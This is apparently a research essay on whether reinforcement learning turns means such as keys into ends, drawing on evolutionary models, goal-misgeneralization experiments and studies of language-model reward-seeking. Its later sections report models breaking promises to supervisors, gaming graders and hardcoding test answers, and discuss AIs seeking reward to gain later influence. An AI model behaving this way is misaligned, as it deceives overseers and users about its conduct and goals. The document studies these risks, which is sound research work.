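Samuelson and Swinkels find the same pattern in several of their examples, but not all. In one, the best design pushes the agent only in the situation where its information is better, because its errors in the other situation happen to cancel out.

The table gives the best liking for each kind of animal, but an animal born with a liking of a third keeps it when it learns more. If it discovers the true value of q, it will eat everything it finds, since food with any chance of success now seems worth eating. It succeeds 50% of the time, no better than an ignorant animal with no liking. The animal storing food for the winter makes a similar mistake. If it learns that the experience of its species points to 10, it will work out that 7 is best, but its liking for 10 will then pull it up to 8.5, because it has counted that experience twice, once as a fact and once as a liking.

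A change in the environment can do more damage. If food becomes so plentiful that going without gives a 2/3 chance of success, the best "liking" becomes a dislike of 1/3. An animal unaware of the change succeeds 60% of the time with the old liking and 67% with none. Telling the animal about the change helps, but it still eats whenever p is above 1/3, when it should eat only if p is above 2/3. By the separating test, this is an altered goal, because the animal knows the facts and still gives up chances of reproducing in order to eat.

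Rayo and Robson interpret modern birth rates this way. As incomes rose, people had fewer children and consumed more of other things, which is hard to explain if they wanted only offspring and easier if they also wanted the things that used to go with having them. This evidence shows that people value more than descendants, but not that their preferences arose as the model describes. Cultural explanations of falling birth rates also compete with biological ones.

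Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that people can partly correct for their evolved urges and aversions by treating them as evidence. A woman who develops a distaste for some food during pregnancy has reason to avoid it even if she does not know why, because the distaste may reflect a danger to the fetus. There is less reason to follow an urge to put on 20 pounds before winter, because the risk of famine has changed. This method requires the person to care about the purpose the urge used to serve, so someone who wants sex but not children has no mistake to correct.

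### Does training work like natural selection?

People who build learning systems face a design problem much like Nature's. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) distinguishes the reward that an agent learns to maximise from the fitness by which its designer judges the result, a distinction it traces back to 2009. A designer may reward a robot for moving its gripper close to an object, touching it and raising it, while caring only about whether the robot reliably picks things up. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014) describes research on agents with limited abilities, which can do better at a task when they learn from a reward other than its true objective, so valuing means can help artificial agents as well as animals.

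In that research, though, someone searches for a good reward. The earliest experiments tried every candidate. A more recent system, Eureka, proposes rewards, trains an agent on each and uses the results to revise them. Like evolution, this search has two levels. Agents learn from the rewards, and the search keeps or discards each reward according to how well its agents perform. Most training has only one level, in which the reward stays the same and the algorithm adjusts a single agent's weights. Evolution also changed likings only between generations, so no animal had to lose an old goal to acquire a new one, whereas a trained agent might.

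The models can still be relevant to such training if an agent that likes keys would earn more reward than one that wants only chests. The two earned the same in the simple maze. But if the agent often fails to recognise which keys fit, and so passes up keys it should have taken, liking keys would raise its reward, just as liking food helped the animal. Whether training then selects this motive depends on what else training could change to get the same reward.

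Samuelson and Swinkels assume that evolution is limited in the changes it can make. A small mutation can make an animal like carrots a little more, but an understanding of vitamin A would take an enormous number of lucky changes. Training alters beliefs and wants through the same weights, so it may be able to correct an agent's mistaken beliefs directly. A language model trained on nutrition textbooks knows about vitamin A before anyone rewards it for feeding people well. Their argument therefore fits a small agent that starts with no knowledge in a maze better than a large model with wide knowledge, and the beginning of training better than the end. However, a liking acquired early might persist after the agent has learned enough to no longer need it.

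These models also work out the best utility function and treat it as a guide to what selection produces. In *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, Robson and Samuelson (2011) note that evolution does not literally solve a maximisation problem. They think the best utility function approximates the outcome if mutation produces a wide enough variety of types and the fitness of each type does not depend on how common the others are. The best liking in Samuelson and Swinkels's model is unusually easy to reach, because every small step towards it raises success. This is encouraging for the comparison with training, which also proceeds by small steps.

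Other flaws may be harder to remove that way. *Kludged* (Ely, 2011) models adaptation in which improvements tend to compensate for a bad design without replacing it. These patches can accumulate and keep behaviour below the optimum forever, even though arbitrarily large innovations keep occurring. Similarly, a trained agent might keep a liking for keys because it compensates for a poor grasp of locks, even when a better grasp of locks would earn it more reward. The patch might equally be unrelated to liking keys, such as a rule to go left.

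An experimenter could test whether ignorance has this effect by training two groups of agents in mazes that differ only in how clearly the keys are marked. In one maze, the marks should be blurred enough that agents pass up too many useful keys early in training. Both groups would then take the separating test. If Samuelson and Swinkels's mechanism operates in training, the agents from the maze with blurred marks should give up more to get a useless key.

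## How training can turn a stored valuation into an end

In the evolutionary models a liking spreads because it pays, as when an animal that enjoys food outlives one that does not. Training might also produce an end that brings no extra reward at all. The argument that it could has four steps:

1. Reward makes useful things score highly in whatever drives the agent's choices. Experiments and mathematics both establish this.
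2. If keys always led to chests in training, nothing in the data separates an agent that wants keys from one that wants only chests. This follows from how training works.
3. When developers stop training and freeze the weights, reward no longer corrects the score. This is a fact about how such systems run.
4. A check such as "fetch the key only if it still opens a chest" may never have made a difference in training, and so may wither. This is a conjecture.

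Without the withering, the agent merely goes on acting on an old number. If the check does wither, the key may become an end.

### How the key gets its score

In an agent with a value function, temporal-difference updates pass the chest's value back to the key. Many systems don't choose by looking up a value, however. Developers often train language models by policy gradients, a method that adjusts the probability of each action directly. In its basic form, as Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* explains, it reinforces each action in proportion to its return, the discounted sum of the rewards from that moment on:

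G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + ...

Picking up a key is never itself rewarded, but it leads to a chest one step later, so its return is 0.9 and training reinforces it nearly as much as opening the chest. Language models usually receive a single reward at the end of an episode. If later rewards count in full, every action in the episode has the same return, however little it contributed to that reward.

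For a choice between two actions with returns G₁ and G₂, let p be the probability of the first. In the simplest version of the method, the log-odds of p change after each run by an average of

ηp(1 − p)(G₁ − G₂)

where η is the step size. With η at 1, an agent that goes left half the time while keys still work raises its log-odds of going left by 0.25 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.15 per run. The factor p(1 − p) makes learning slow when the agent hardly ever tries one of the actions.

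*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* extends this reasoning from actions to what produces them. It uses the term "cognitive pattern" for any computation inside an AI that influences its actions, and predicts that a pattern will gain influence if it leads to behaviour that training reinforces. A motivation is a cognitive pattern that favours actions the AI believes will lead to some outcome, such as holding a key. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, describes a related framework in which rewarding a behaviour well makes the model more skilful at it and also strengthens the motive behind it, at the expense of other motives the model might have acted on.

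Researchers can watch the behaviour become more frequent and more skilful. The claim about motives is harder to check, because "motivation" in the behavioural selection model summarises what an AI does without describing its internal machinery. We can therefore safely say that training gives keys a high score, but not yet that it makes the agent want them.

### What the data cannot separate

Suppose an agent acts sometimes on a desire for chests alone and sometimes on a desire for both chests and keys. If both desires always lead it left, it earns the same return either way, so G₁ − G₂ is zero. If the odds start at four to one in favour of wanting only chests, training will on average leave them there, however long it runs.

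Trained systems have learned the wrong one of two features that always occurred together. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right because the coin it was meant to collect was always there, and a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that training constrains motivations least.

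The behavioural selection model describes three kinds of AI that could earn the highest possible reward. The first wants reward itself, or something closely tied to the process that reinforces its behaviour. The second wants something it can get only by having influence after training, and earns reward as a means to that. The third has a patchwork of motives, each suited to some part of its training. An agent that likes keys is of this third kind. It needs other motives too, because an agent that wanted only keys might pick one up and never open the chest.

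When several motives fit the data equally well, other influences determine which one the AI learns. In the model, these influences are like the prior in Bayesian reasoning, which matters most when the evidence favours no hypothesis. A motive might have an advantage because the AI already had it before reinforcement learning began, because it takes fewer parameters to represent, or because it needs less computation to act on. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* adds that what a model learns can depend heavily on the strategies it happens to explore first. So an altered goal is possible when the data is ambiguous, but the ambiguity alone doesn't make it likely.

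### After the weights are frozen

The look-up agent in the maze stopped going for the key after some useless trips. If its weights had been frozen before those trips, it would have kept going left forever, acting on an outdated valuation like the household that stopped updating the value of its deposit.

Freezing the weights fits the common view of learning as finding the solution to a task. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) criticises the field for treating learning this way rather than as adaptation. Developers can instead keep training a system while it is in use, so that reward continues to correct it.

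Freezing an agent's weights prevents reward from correcting it, but the agent may still be able to correct itself by reasoning. A language model can read that the locks have changed, work out that the key is now useless and take the coin. Reasoning helps only if the agent still evaluates keys by what they lead to.

### The check that may wither

The conjecture about withering comes from discussions of reward, which is a different means. Imagine an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible in the distant future. It realises that it will have influence later only if it earns reward now, so it seeks reward as a means. In principle it also needs a check, such as "stop seeking reward if that no longer helps to make paperclips". But if seeking reward is the best strategy throughout training, the check never changes what the AI does.

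Redwood Research suggests that circuitry "never used during training" might atrophy, if it ever arose, leaving an AI that seeks reward for its own sake. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* lists the same idea, which it calls "the instrumental becomes the terminal", as one consideration among several. It adds that heavier training would eventually outweigh some influences, such as habits from pretraining, but not this one. Neither work reports an experiment showing that such circuitry atrophies.

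The same reasoning applies to keys. As long as every key opens a chest, an agent that fetches keys only to open chests gains nothing by checking whether the keys still work.

An unused check could disappear in at least two ways. Developers often use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step unless the training signal pushes it back. If the shrinkage is 0.01% per step, a weight that gets no such push falls to half its size after about 6,900 steps and to a thousandth after about 69,000. Other learning might also overwrite the check, since nothing in the training signal protects it. Without weight decay or overwriting, an unused check could remain in place.

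The conjecture is weakest if the agent has no separate check for keys. A check used only for keys could be lost through disuse, but an agent that works out the consequences of everything it does keeps practising on doors, ladders and bridges, and may apply the same reasoning the first time a key fails. Large language models clearly have some general ability to work out consequences, but they may not use it every time they see a key.

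The agent may also never have formed a check. It may have come to like keys directly, because that was the easiest thing to learn that earned reward. The agent would then never have seen keys as a means, though someone who knew why the training rewarded fetching them would. It would behave the same way after the locks changed.

### Three agents on the left path

Three different agents might go left after the locks change, and they would be indistinguishable on the first trip. The first has an outdated valuation and will correct it once it thinks the matter through. The second has a valuation that it never updates, because nothing prompts it to or because it can't. The third wants keys for their own sake.

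| What happens | Stale valuation | Valuation never refreshed | Altered goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent learns about the locks and has time to think | Takes the coin | Still fetches the key | Still fetches the key |
| Someone gets the agent to recompute the key's value | Takes the coin | Takes the coin | Still fetches the key |
| A useless key lies on a route the agent has never practised | Leaves it | Usually leaves it | Looks for a way to reach it |

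To distinguish an agent that never refreshes its valuation from one with an altered goal, the experimenter has to trigger a refresh, since both may otherwise go left forever. With a language model, the experimenter could ask it to write down, before it moves, what the key will lead to and what that is worth. If the model writes that the key is useless and takes the coin, the old valuation had persisted only because nothing had prompted the model to revise it. If it writes that the key is useless but fetches it anyway, an altered goal is more likely, though the model may also have failed to use its written conclusion when choosing what to do.

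A small agent that only looks up numbers cannot do this exercise, but testing it on an unfamiliar route to a key provides some evidence. An agent that relies on lookup has no stored values for the steps along that route, whereas an agent that wants keys and can plan will work out how to get there. The evidence is not decisive, because a planner that searches a few moves ahead and scores the result by a stored value for "holding a key" would also find the route, just as the household with a deposit planned sensibly around an outdated number.

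A mistaken belief can produce the same behaviour as a changed end. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* considers an AI that writes code and loses reward because it refuses to hardcode the answer to a faulty test. Training could make the AI want to pass tests by any means, or it could leave the AI still wanting to help the developers but believing that they want hardcoded answers. Convincing the AI that the developers don't want hardcoded answers would help show which had happened, because only an AI acting on the false belief would then have a reason to stop.

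Højmark and colleagues built a test around this sort of change in belief. They used synthetic documents to teach a model that its grader likes one thing and that another authority, such as its users, likes something else, and observed whose preferences it followed. If the model's behaviour changes with its beliefs about what the grader likes, that behaviour is not a fixed habit. Apollo Research reports that the average shift towards the grader was 86% in a model the team had trained to exploit flaws in its reward, against 33% in the unmodified model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) found no such effect of training in the open model Olmo 3. The test can show that a model is trying to please its grader, but not whether it wants to do so as an end in itself or as a means to a further goal.

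### Learning, planning and broken links

Continued training works against this mechanism, since fetching useless keys earns less reward than taking the coin, but it works slowly once the habit is strong. After the locks change, going left for the keys returns 0 and going right for the coin returns 0.3. With a step size of 1, the policy-gradient formula implies that an agent that takes the coin in 1% of runs needs about 360 runs to reach 50%. An agent that starts at 0.1% needs about 3,400. An agent that starts at zero would never learn to take the coin, because it would never discover what the coin was worth. The behavioural selection model has a similar example, in which an AI learns early that it gets caught when it tries a certain cheat, and so never finds a subtler version that would have earned more reward.

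Planning acts faster, because an agent that traces the key to a shut chest need not make any useless trips. Developers don't have to build a planner in. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan, 2026) reports that agents trained to forage in simulated arenas developed implicit planning without one. But once an agent wants keys for their own sake, better planning will help it get more of them, so planning is a safeguard mainly while the agent's valuations are still forming.

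Developers can also break the link between means and end during training. Suppose that in one run in twenty the key fits nothing, and a sign at the fork indicates this. An agent that likes keys enough to fetch one anyway loses 0.3 in each of these runs, so training gradually weakens the liking. These runs also exercise the check.

This remedy has the same limitation as the separating test. An agent whose degree of conflation β is below a third takes the coin whenever it sees the sign. It therefore earns exactly as much as an agent that cares only about chests, so training does not push β lower. Also varying the coin's value, sometimes down to almost nothing, would put pressure on weaker likings, though the pressure weakens as the stakes shrink.

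The agent might also learn something narrower than its trainers intended. According to the behavioural selection model, motivations can depend on context, so an agent could stop wanting keys when it sees a sign but go on wanting them everywhere else. If someone later emptied the chests without putting up a sign, the agent would still want keys. Training would have to break the link in many different ways to make this context-dependent motivation harder to learn than caring about chests.

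### Variety and the pursuit of reward

The more training varies, the more an agent may gain from thinking about reward directly. Although developers can break the link between keys and chests, they cannot break the link between reward and reinforcement. Keys are useful in some tasks and useless in others, but training reinforces getting reward in all of them.

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward-hacking. A reward-seeking model reasons about what would earn reward and acts accordingly. It may behave just as its designers hoped, for instance by declining to hardcode a test because a grader would probably notice. Reward-hacking means earning high reward through actions that the designers did not intend. A simple agent can do this by exploiting a flaw in its reward, without having any concept of reward.

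*Physics of RL*, which appeared in March 2026, offers a toy model of when reward-seeking should take over. It sorts each attempt at a task into one of two types, depending on whether the agent reasons about reward or relies on a local skill. Three quantities then matter:

- The skill gap is how much more the agent earns when it reasons about reward than when it does not.
- Learnability is how fast each way of working improves with practice.
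- Transfer is how far a change in one environment carries over to others.

In a single environment, reward-seeking can beat the local skill if it starts ahead and the local skill does not catch up too quickly. If both start equal, reward-seeking can still win by improving much faster. With many environments, each one where reward-seeking succeeds makes the agent slightly more likely to try it in the others.

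A stripped-down version shows how sharp the effect can be. Suppose the agent reasons about reward in 1% of attempts and then earns 1, while its local skills start by earning 0.5. Practice closes the local shortfall at a rate of 5% per round, or less if the agent seldom uses the local skill. Each environment passes on a tenth of its change in the log-odds of reward-seeking to every other, and local skills do not transfer at all. If training continues until the local skills have caught up, and η is 1, the final share of reward-seeking p satisfies

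log(p/(1 − p)) − 1/p = log(p₀/(1 − p₀)) − 1/p₀ + 10[1 + 0.1(N − 1)]

where p₀ is the initial share and N is the number of environments. (The formula treats training as a smooth process.)

| Environments | Final share of reward-seeking |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% |
| 50 | 2.4% |
| 90 | 23% |
| 100 | 99.6% |

Reward-seeking reaches half of all attempts at about 94 environments. If it starts ten times rarer, at 0.1%, it needs about 996 environments, roughly ten times as many. This matches *Physics of RL*, where the boundary is close to a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Reward-seeking also increased with variety in the paper's simulations of environments that differed from one another, provided that reasoning about reward helped on average and transferred at least as well as local skills.

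The results depend on those provisos. One reader of the post objected that reward-seeking might still require local skill, since an agent that knows what the grader wants must also be able to do the task. In that case, the reader argued, the extra reasoning would take effort and bring no benefit. Another problem is that other abilities, such as arithmetic, also transfer across many tasks, and an agent can be good at arithmetic without wanting anything in particular. *Physics of RL* describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic, including the assumption that getting better at a task in one way never helps with the other.

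In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues introduce a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which describes quantitatively which training pressures make a model's trait more or less common. They tested it on several training pipelines and models, and they offer such measurements as a shared basis for testing arguments about training that have so far been mostly qualitative. Researchers might use them to test the argument that when the same amount of computation is spread over more environments, each local skill gets less practice and remains weak for longer, while a strategy that transfers benefits from practice in all of them.

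Varied training may therefore make an agent less likely to end up wanting keys, but more likely to end up wanting reward for its own sake. If the agent at first seeks reward as a means to something else, it has many opportunities to practise seeking reward and little occasion to consider why it does so.

### Do means and ends fit such agents at all?

The four steps assume that there is a fact about whether an agent wants keys as a means or as an end. The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubts that this is a good way to describe minds that grow. He compares goals to genes. Plants' genes for chlorophyll came early, and so many other genes have evolved to work with them that evolution can't easily replace them without breaking what depends on them. Because they have lasted so long and so many other genes work with them, one might mistake chlorophyll for the purpose of the plant. Ngo thinks that human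 values grow similarly. People begin with a few early values and find strategies that serve them, those strategies become hard to change, and later strategies build on them. He would ask which goals have power over which others, and which are easiest to replace, instead of sorting goals into means and ends.

On this view, the key becomes harder to give up as more of the agent comes to rely on fetching it. If an agent learned about keys early and later built its ways of exploring, judging progress and choosing routes around them, it would find keys hard to give up even if they had never acquired any value of their own.

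In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) says he thinks the current vocabulary for describing language models is probably slowing alignment research, and that terms closer to how training works, such as "cognitive patterns", might be more useful. Researchers can describe how strong a pattern is and in which contexts it is active without deciding whether it is a means or an end.

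One critic replies that Ngo's account makes false predictions about people. The critic notes that many people do a job for years without coming to love it, while others love an activity the first time they try it, with no practical reason for doing it. Another critic defends the distinction between means and ends, arguing that new facts can give someone a reason to drop a means but not an end. The separating test relies on the same difference.

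The example of jobs counts against any claim that useful strategies always become ends, but it is less damaging to the conjecture about withering, because people are regularly reminded what a job is for. They receive a payslip each month, look forward to holidays and compare offers from other employers, and most would stop turning up if the pay stopped, so they keep using the check. The conjecture predicts an altered goal only where the means has never failed and the agent has never had to choose between it and the end. Love at first try shows that some ends were never means, and neither Ngo's account nor the four steps would explain those.

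A weaker form of Ngo's point about dependence survives the criticism. Much of an agent's behaviour may depend on keys without keys being an end, and such an agent might take a long time to change course even after it had worked out that they were useless. To that extent "means" and "end" are too coarse, because they leave out how much an agent would have to rebuild. The distinction still matters because two agents that both depend heavily on keys can respond differently to an easy way of doing without them. An agent that values keys only as a means would welcome it, while one that values them as an end would turn it down.

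## Experiments on what trained agents come to value

The maze with a key and a chest is a simplified version of an experiment in the 2021 paper *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The experiment used a modified game from Procgen, a set of arcade-style games whose levels a program generates at random. The agent walks through a maze, picks up keys and uses one key to open each chest. It earns reward only for opening chests. In training, each level had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, but in testing the ratio was reversed, so half the keys were useless.

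The trained agents took detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, which gained them nothing and delayed their reward. A corner of the screen outside the maze showed the keys an agent was already carrying, and occasionally an agent spent the rest of a level trying to reach them. An agent that wanted to own keys would have no reason to chase ones it already had, so the agents seem to have been drawn to anything resembling a key. The researchers describe this behaviour without counting surplus keys, but average reward was much lower on the test levels than in training.

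The agents may simply have been following a rule that worked well when keys were scarce, so the experiment doesn't show that they had come to want keys for their own sake. They could see every key and chest in the maze, so they did not lack information. But each agent was a feedforward network, which turns the current image directly into a move and remembers nothing from one step to the next, so it could not reconsider even if given more time.

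Another result from the same study suggests that "rule" is a better description here than "stored valuation". In these agents, a critic estimates the value of each state and an actor chooses the moves. The actor learns from the critic's estimates but does not use them when moving. In a second game, CoinRun, the coin always lay beside a wall at the right-hand end of the level during training. The researchers then let agents walk through the wall. The critic gave the highest value to standing just in front of it, so an agent acting on its stored valuations would have stopped there. The actor walked straight through in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall.

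### Making surplus keys expensive

In CoinRun, moving the coin to a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) investigates how rare such revealing levels can be, again using keys and chests. Its ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and its revealing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. A run ends when the agent has opened as many chests as the level allows, or after 128 steps.

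The method relies on regret, which is the reward an agent misses on a level by not playing it perfectly:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here π is the agent's policy, θ is the level, V is the expected total reward, and the maximum is over all possible policies π′. Suppose an agent with a weakness for keys loses 0.4 reward on each revealing level and nothing on the others. If 1% of levels are revealing, the weakness lowers its average reward by only 0.004, and ordinary training may never remove it. Minimax regret training instead trains the agent on levels that an adversary chooses for their high regret. An ideal adversary would choose only revealing levels, so the weakness would lower the agent's average reward by the full 0.4.

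Two theorems make the contrast precise for rewards scaled between 0 and 1. Ordinary training that stops within ε of the best average reward can leave the agent pursuing the wrong goal if the levels that would reveal this make up at most a share ε of all levels. An agent within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret is also within ε of the best average reward on any mixture of levels.

Real adversaries are less capable. The simpler one in the study stores high-regret levels and replays them. A more advanced one, ACCEL, also edits stored levels to make similar ones, for example by moving a wall or a key. Both have to estimate regret. They can compare the agent's current score with its best past score on that level, or with the true maximum, which the researchers computed by checking 21,600 orders of collecting keys and chests.

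With ordinary training, agents kept over-collecting keys until about 10% of the levels were revealing. ACCEL with the true maximum prevented this at every positive share of revealing levels tested, down to one in 100,000. But ACCEL with the estimated maximum, which is the agent's best score so far, did worse than ordinary training. An agent seldom gets a good score by luck when chests are rare, so this estimate was low and the agent's regret on revealing levels looked small. Agents with low rewards also carried more keys on revealing levels.

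So training can remove most key-seeking if seeking keys lowers the agent's reward often enough. We cannot tell from the study whether training removed a rule or a desire, because the agents were again networks without memory. A weak liking for keys could also remain after training, because short delays barely reduce reward. Each step of delay shrinks later rewards by 0.1%, so a 20-step detour reduces the reward still to come by about 2%, and a 128-step delay reduces it by 12%. An agent loses a lot only if it runs out of time.

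### Old goals after retraining

Modern AI systems go through several stages of training, so a goal learned in one stage might persist into later ones. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with agents that walk through small mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They trained 12 agents on one object each, then retrained eight copies of every agent, each on a different object, which gave 96 more agents. They tested all 108 on the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, with 100 mazes per pair, and recorded which object the agent reached first.

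Nothing in the training required the agents to have consistent preferences between objects they had never seen together. To test for consistency, Brown and Young gave each object a score s for each agent and assumed that the agent chooses A over B with probability

1/(1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

Chess ratings work the same way. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and predicted the rest. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would favour in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, leaving out near ties. (This figure is an average over a larger set of 298 agents, some of which trained with a second, worthless object in the maze.)

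We would expect an agent with a utility function to have a single scale of preferences, but an agent that looks up old numbers also has one, just as a shop's price list is consistent even when it is out of date. The 89.7% figure therefore shows that the agents' preferences are orderly, but not whether they value the objects as ends.

The preferences also depended on earlier training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly favoured blue things and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned less about the new feature. An agent trained on a red object and then on a red cross came to value red even more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

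Brown and Young explain both effects with a model of how values move during training. An object's value v is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape, and the agent goes to the object with probability exp(v)/(1 + exp(v)). Training raises the values of the current goal's features until v reaches a ceiling, 1/τ, where τ is a number fitted to the data. If training on one feature does not spill over to others, each feature of the goal gains

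[k/(k_colour + k_shape)] × (1/τ − v₀)

where v₀ is the goal's value when the stage begins and k measures how readily the agent learns about that feature. The fitted k is 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 1.6 for black, the colour of the maze's walls. An agent trained on a black cross therefore puts about 85% of the new value on the shape. The full model includes spillovers and uses 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents.

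Both effects appear in a simple version of the model, where the ceiling is 1, every value starts at zero and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a blue diamond gives blue and diamond 0.5 each. Retraining on a red cross gives red and cross 0.5 each and leaves the old values alone, so the old goal is still worth as much as the new one. If the first goal is instead a red diamond, the red cross is already worth 0.5 when retraining begins, because it is red. Only 0.5 remains to be learned, so red rises to 0.75 and cross reaches just 0.25. The red diamond is then worth 1.25, while the red cross is worth 1. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking. An animal that already has a reliable signal of food learns little about a second signal presented with the first.

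The model predicted the agents' preferred outcome in 88% of clear-cut cases, compared with 77% for a version given only the last goal. A version given both goals but not their order did almost as well, at 87%. So the agents' first goals mattered, but the order of the goals mattered much less. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, with one kind of network and one training method, so the fitted numbers may not apply to other systems.

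These results show values persisting, but not a means becoming an end. The first object was never a means, since reaching it earned reward directly. Whenever the second goal was a different object, the old one never appeared in the second stage, so the agents had no chance to learn that it no longer earned reward. Given its experience, an agent that wanted only reward would have been right to go to a blue diamond. In the model, a worthless object's features lose value if it appears beside the goal and attracts the agent. The old values may have persisted here simply because nothing corrected them.

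### Beliefs about the grader

For a language model, what has always led to reward may be the approval of a grader, the automated process that scores its answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether OpenAI's reasoning model o3 followed its grader's preferences at four stages of a training run. The run was meant to increase the model's capabilities and included no safety training, so the tested versions were not the ones OpenAI released.

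They trained two copies of each model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents claimed that the grader preferred one style of Python code and that users preferred another. For the other copy, they claimed the reverse. The measure is

gap = rate(grader likes f, users dislike f) − rate(grader dislikes f, users like f)

where f is a style, such as a compact way of building lists, and "rate" is how often the model uses it. If the first copy used the style 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. The opposition between grader and users is essential. In early trials with documents about only one party, models inferred that the others probably had the same taste, so a model could adopt the grader's style in order to please users.

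Højmark and colleagues repeated this for three styles and for every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late stages in all three of the grader's pairings, while the gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on some tests and weak or uncertain on others.

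Another experiment involved higher stakes than coding style. In it, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. In the documents, the grader and OpenAI's leadership disagreed, with one wanting the task finished and the other wanting honesty. The table shows how often models broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Grader wants the task finished | Grader wants honesty | Difference |
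|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, which put the model under pressure to falsify reports, gave a similar pattern. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) also describes a case in which a user asked a late-stage model for a random odd number. A stray note in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

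To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to three models they had trained to please a known party. On short Python tasks it identified the right party every time. On three other tests, its results for the model trained to please users pointed slightly towards the grader instead. They attribute this to weak training of that model. The measure could therefore be somewhat biased towards the grader, but a constant bias would not explain why the gap grew during training.

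The test still cannot distinguish a model that values approval as an end from one that seeks it as a means, for example to avoid modification, because the two behave alike as long as approval seems to have consequences. A variant of the method might separate them by using documents in which the grader's scores no longer affect training, deployment or anything else. A model that sought approval as a means would then lose its reason to please the grader, if it believed the documents and thought through their implications.

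### How stable are a language model's preferences?

Economists have tried to estimate the utility functions of language models with the methods they use on people. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) gave choice problems to models that anyone can download, most with 7 to 27 billion parameters. In one, the dictator game, the model divides a sum of money between itself and someone else, who has no say. A purely selfish player would keep everything, but most of the models split the money roughly equally.

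The economists interpreted this with a standard utility function in which people dislike inequality. A player who keeps a share 1 − p and gives away p, up to a half, gets

(1 − p) − b(1 − 2p)

where b is the player's dislike of being ahead. Giving away another penny costs a penny but narrows the gap by two, so it is worthwhile if b is more than a half. A player who splits the money equally must therefore have a b of at least a half. Cook and colleagues estimated that the models disliked inequality more than people typically do in such experiments.

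These preferences were easy to shift. When the economists disguised the problem, for instance as a currency exchange, the models kept more for themselves. Switching from the first person to the third also changed their choices systematically, as did control vectors, which alter a model's internal activity directly. Asking a model to play a character with a particular background had less effect.

Some of these shifts are better evidence of unstable preferences than others. If the disguise hides the other person, an agent that dislikes inequality has no reason to share, so its utility function may not have changed. A control vector could change a model's preferences, its beliefs or only how it answers. The switch from first to third person is stronger evidence if the payoffs stay the same, because a utility function over outcomes should not depend on grammatical person.

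The second problem was a job search, in which the model's choice to accept a wage offer or wait for another reveals its patience. Suppose each offer is equally likely to be 1 or 2 a month for life, and a searcher earns nothing while waiting. If next month's money counts for δ times as much as this month's, refusing the low offer makes sense only when δ is above two thirds. Cook and colleagues inferred the models' patience in this way, but the models' choices were harder to reconcile with any consistent utility function than in the dictator game, and their preferences were more fragile.

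In their reasoning, the models also sometimes recognised famous games and recalled research on them, so an equal split might be a remembered answer rather than a preference. The study does not try to separate these explanations. It also does not follow a model through training or make a former means useless, so it cannot distinguish a stale valuation from an altered goal. If a change of wording can shift a model's choices, tests of that distinction should use nearly identical instructions for useful and useless keys, or the wording might produce the difference in results.

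### The missing experiment

None of these studies runs the full separating test, which requires an agent that knows its former means is useless, can replan, and must give something up to get that means.

| Study | Does it test a former means? | Does the agent know it is useless? | Can the agent replan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* | Yes, surplus keys | It can see the surplus | Hardly |
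| *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* | Yes, surplus keys | It can see the surplus | Hardly |
| Brown and Young | No, the objects earned reward directly | No | Hardly |
| Højmark and colleagues | Perhaps, the grader's approval | No, approval still seems to matter | Yes |
| Cook and colleagues | No | Does not apply | To some extent |

Choosing an agent is hard because it must be able to replan and its goals must come from training. A program that searches through possible moves and scores them by the true reward can replan, but its designers fixed its goals, so it could never come to want keys. If it scores the end of its search with a learned value function, it may fetch a key because of an outdated value estimate. A language model avoids the first problem, because its goals come from training, and reduces the second, because it can follow a plan to the end in words. The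 experimenter could train one on text versions of the maze, with a key on one path and a coin on the other, and then freeze its weights.

The experiment would need at least four groups, each with several copies trained from different random seeds:

| Group | Training | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable keys | Every key opens a chest | The case in question |
| Signposted failures | One key in twenty opens nothing, and a sign says so | Gives the model practice in checking |
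| Rewarded keys | Each key also earns 0.3 by itself | Shows how a model that has reason to want keys behaves in the test |
| No maze training | None | Measures how often an untrained model picks up useless keys |
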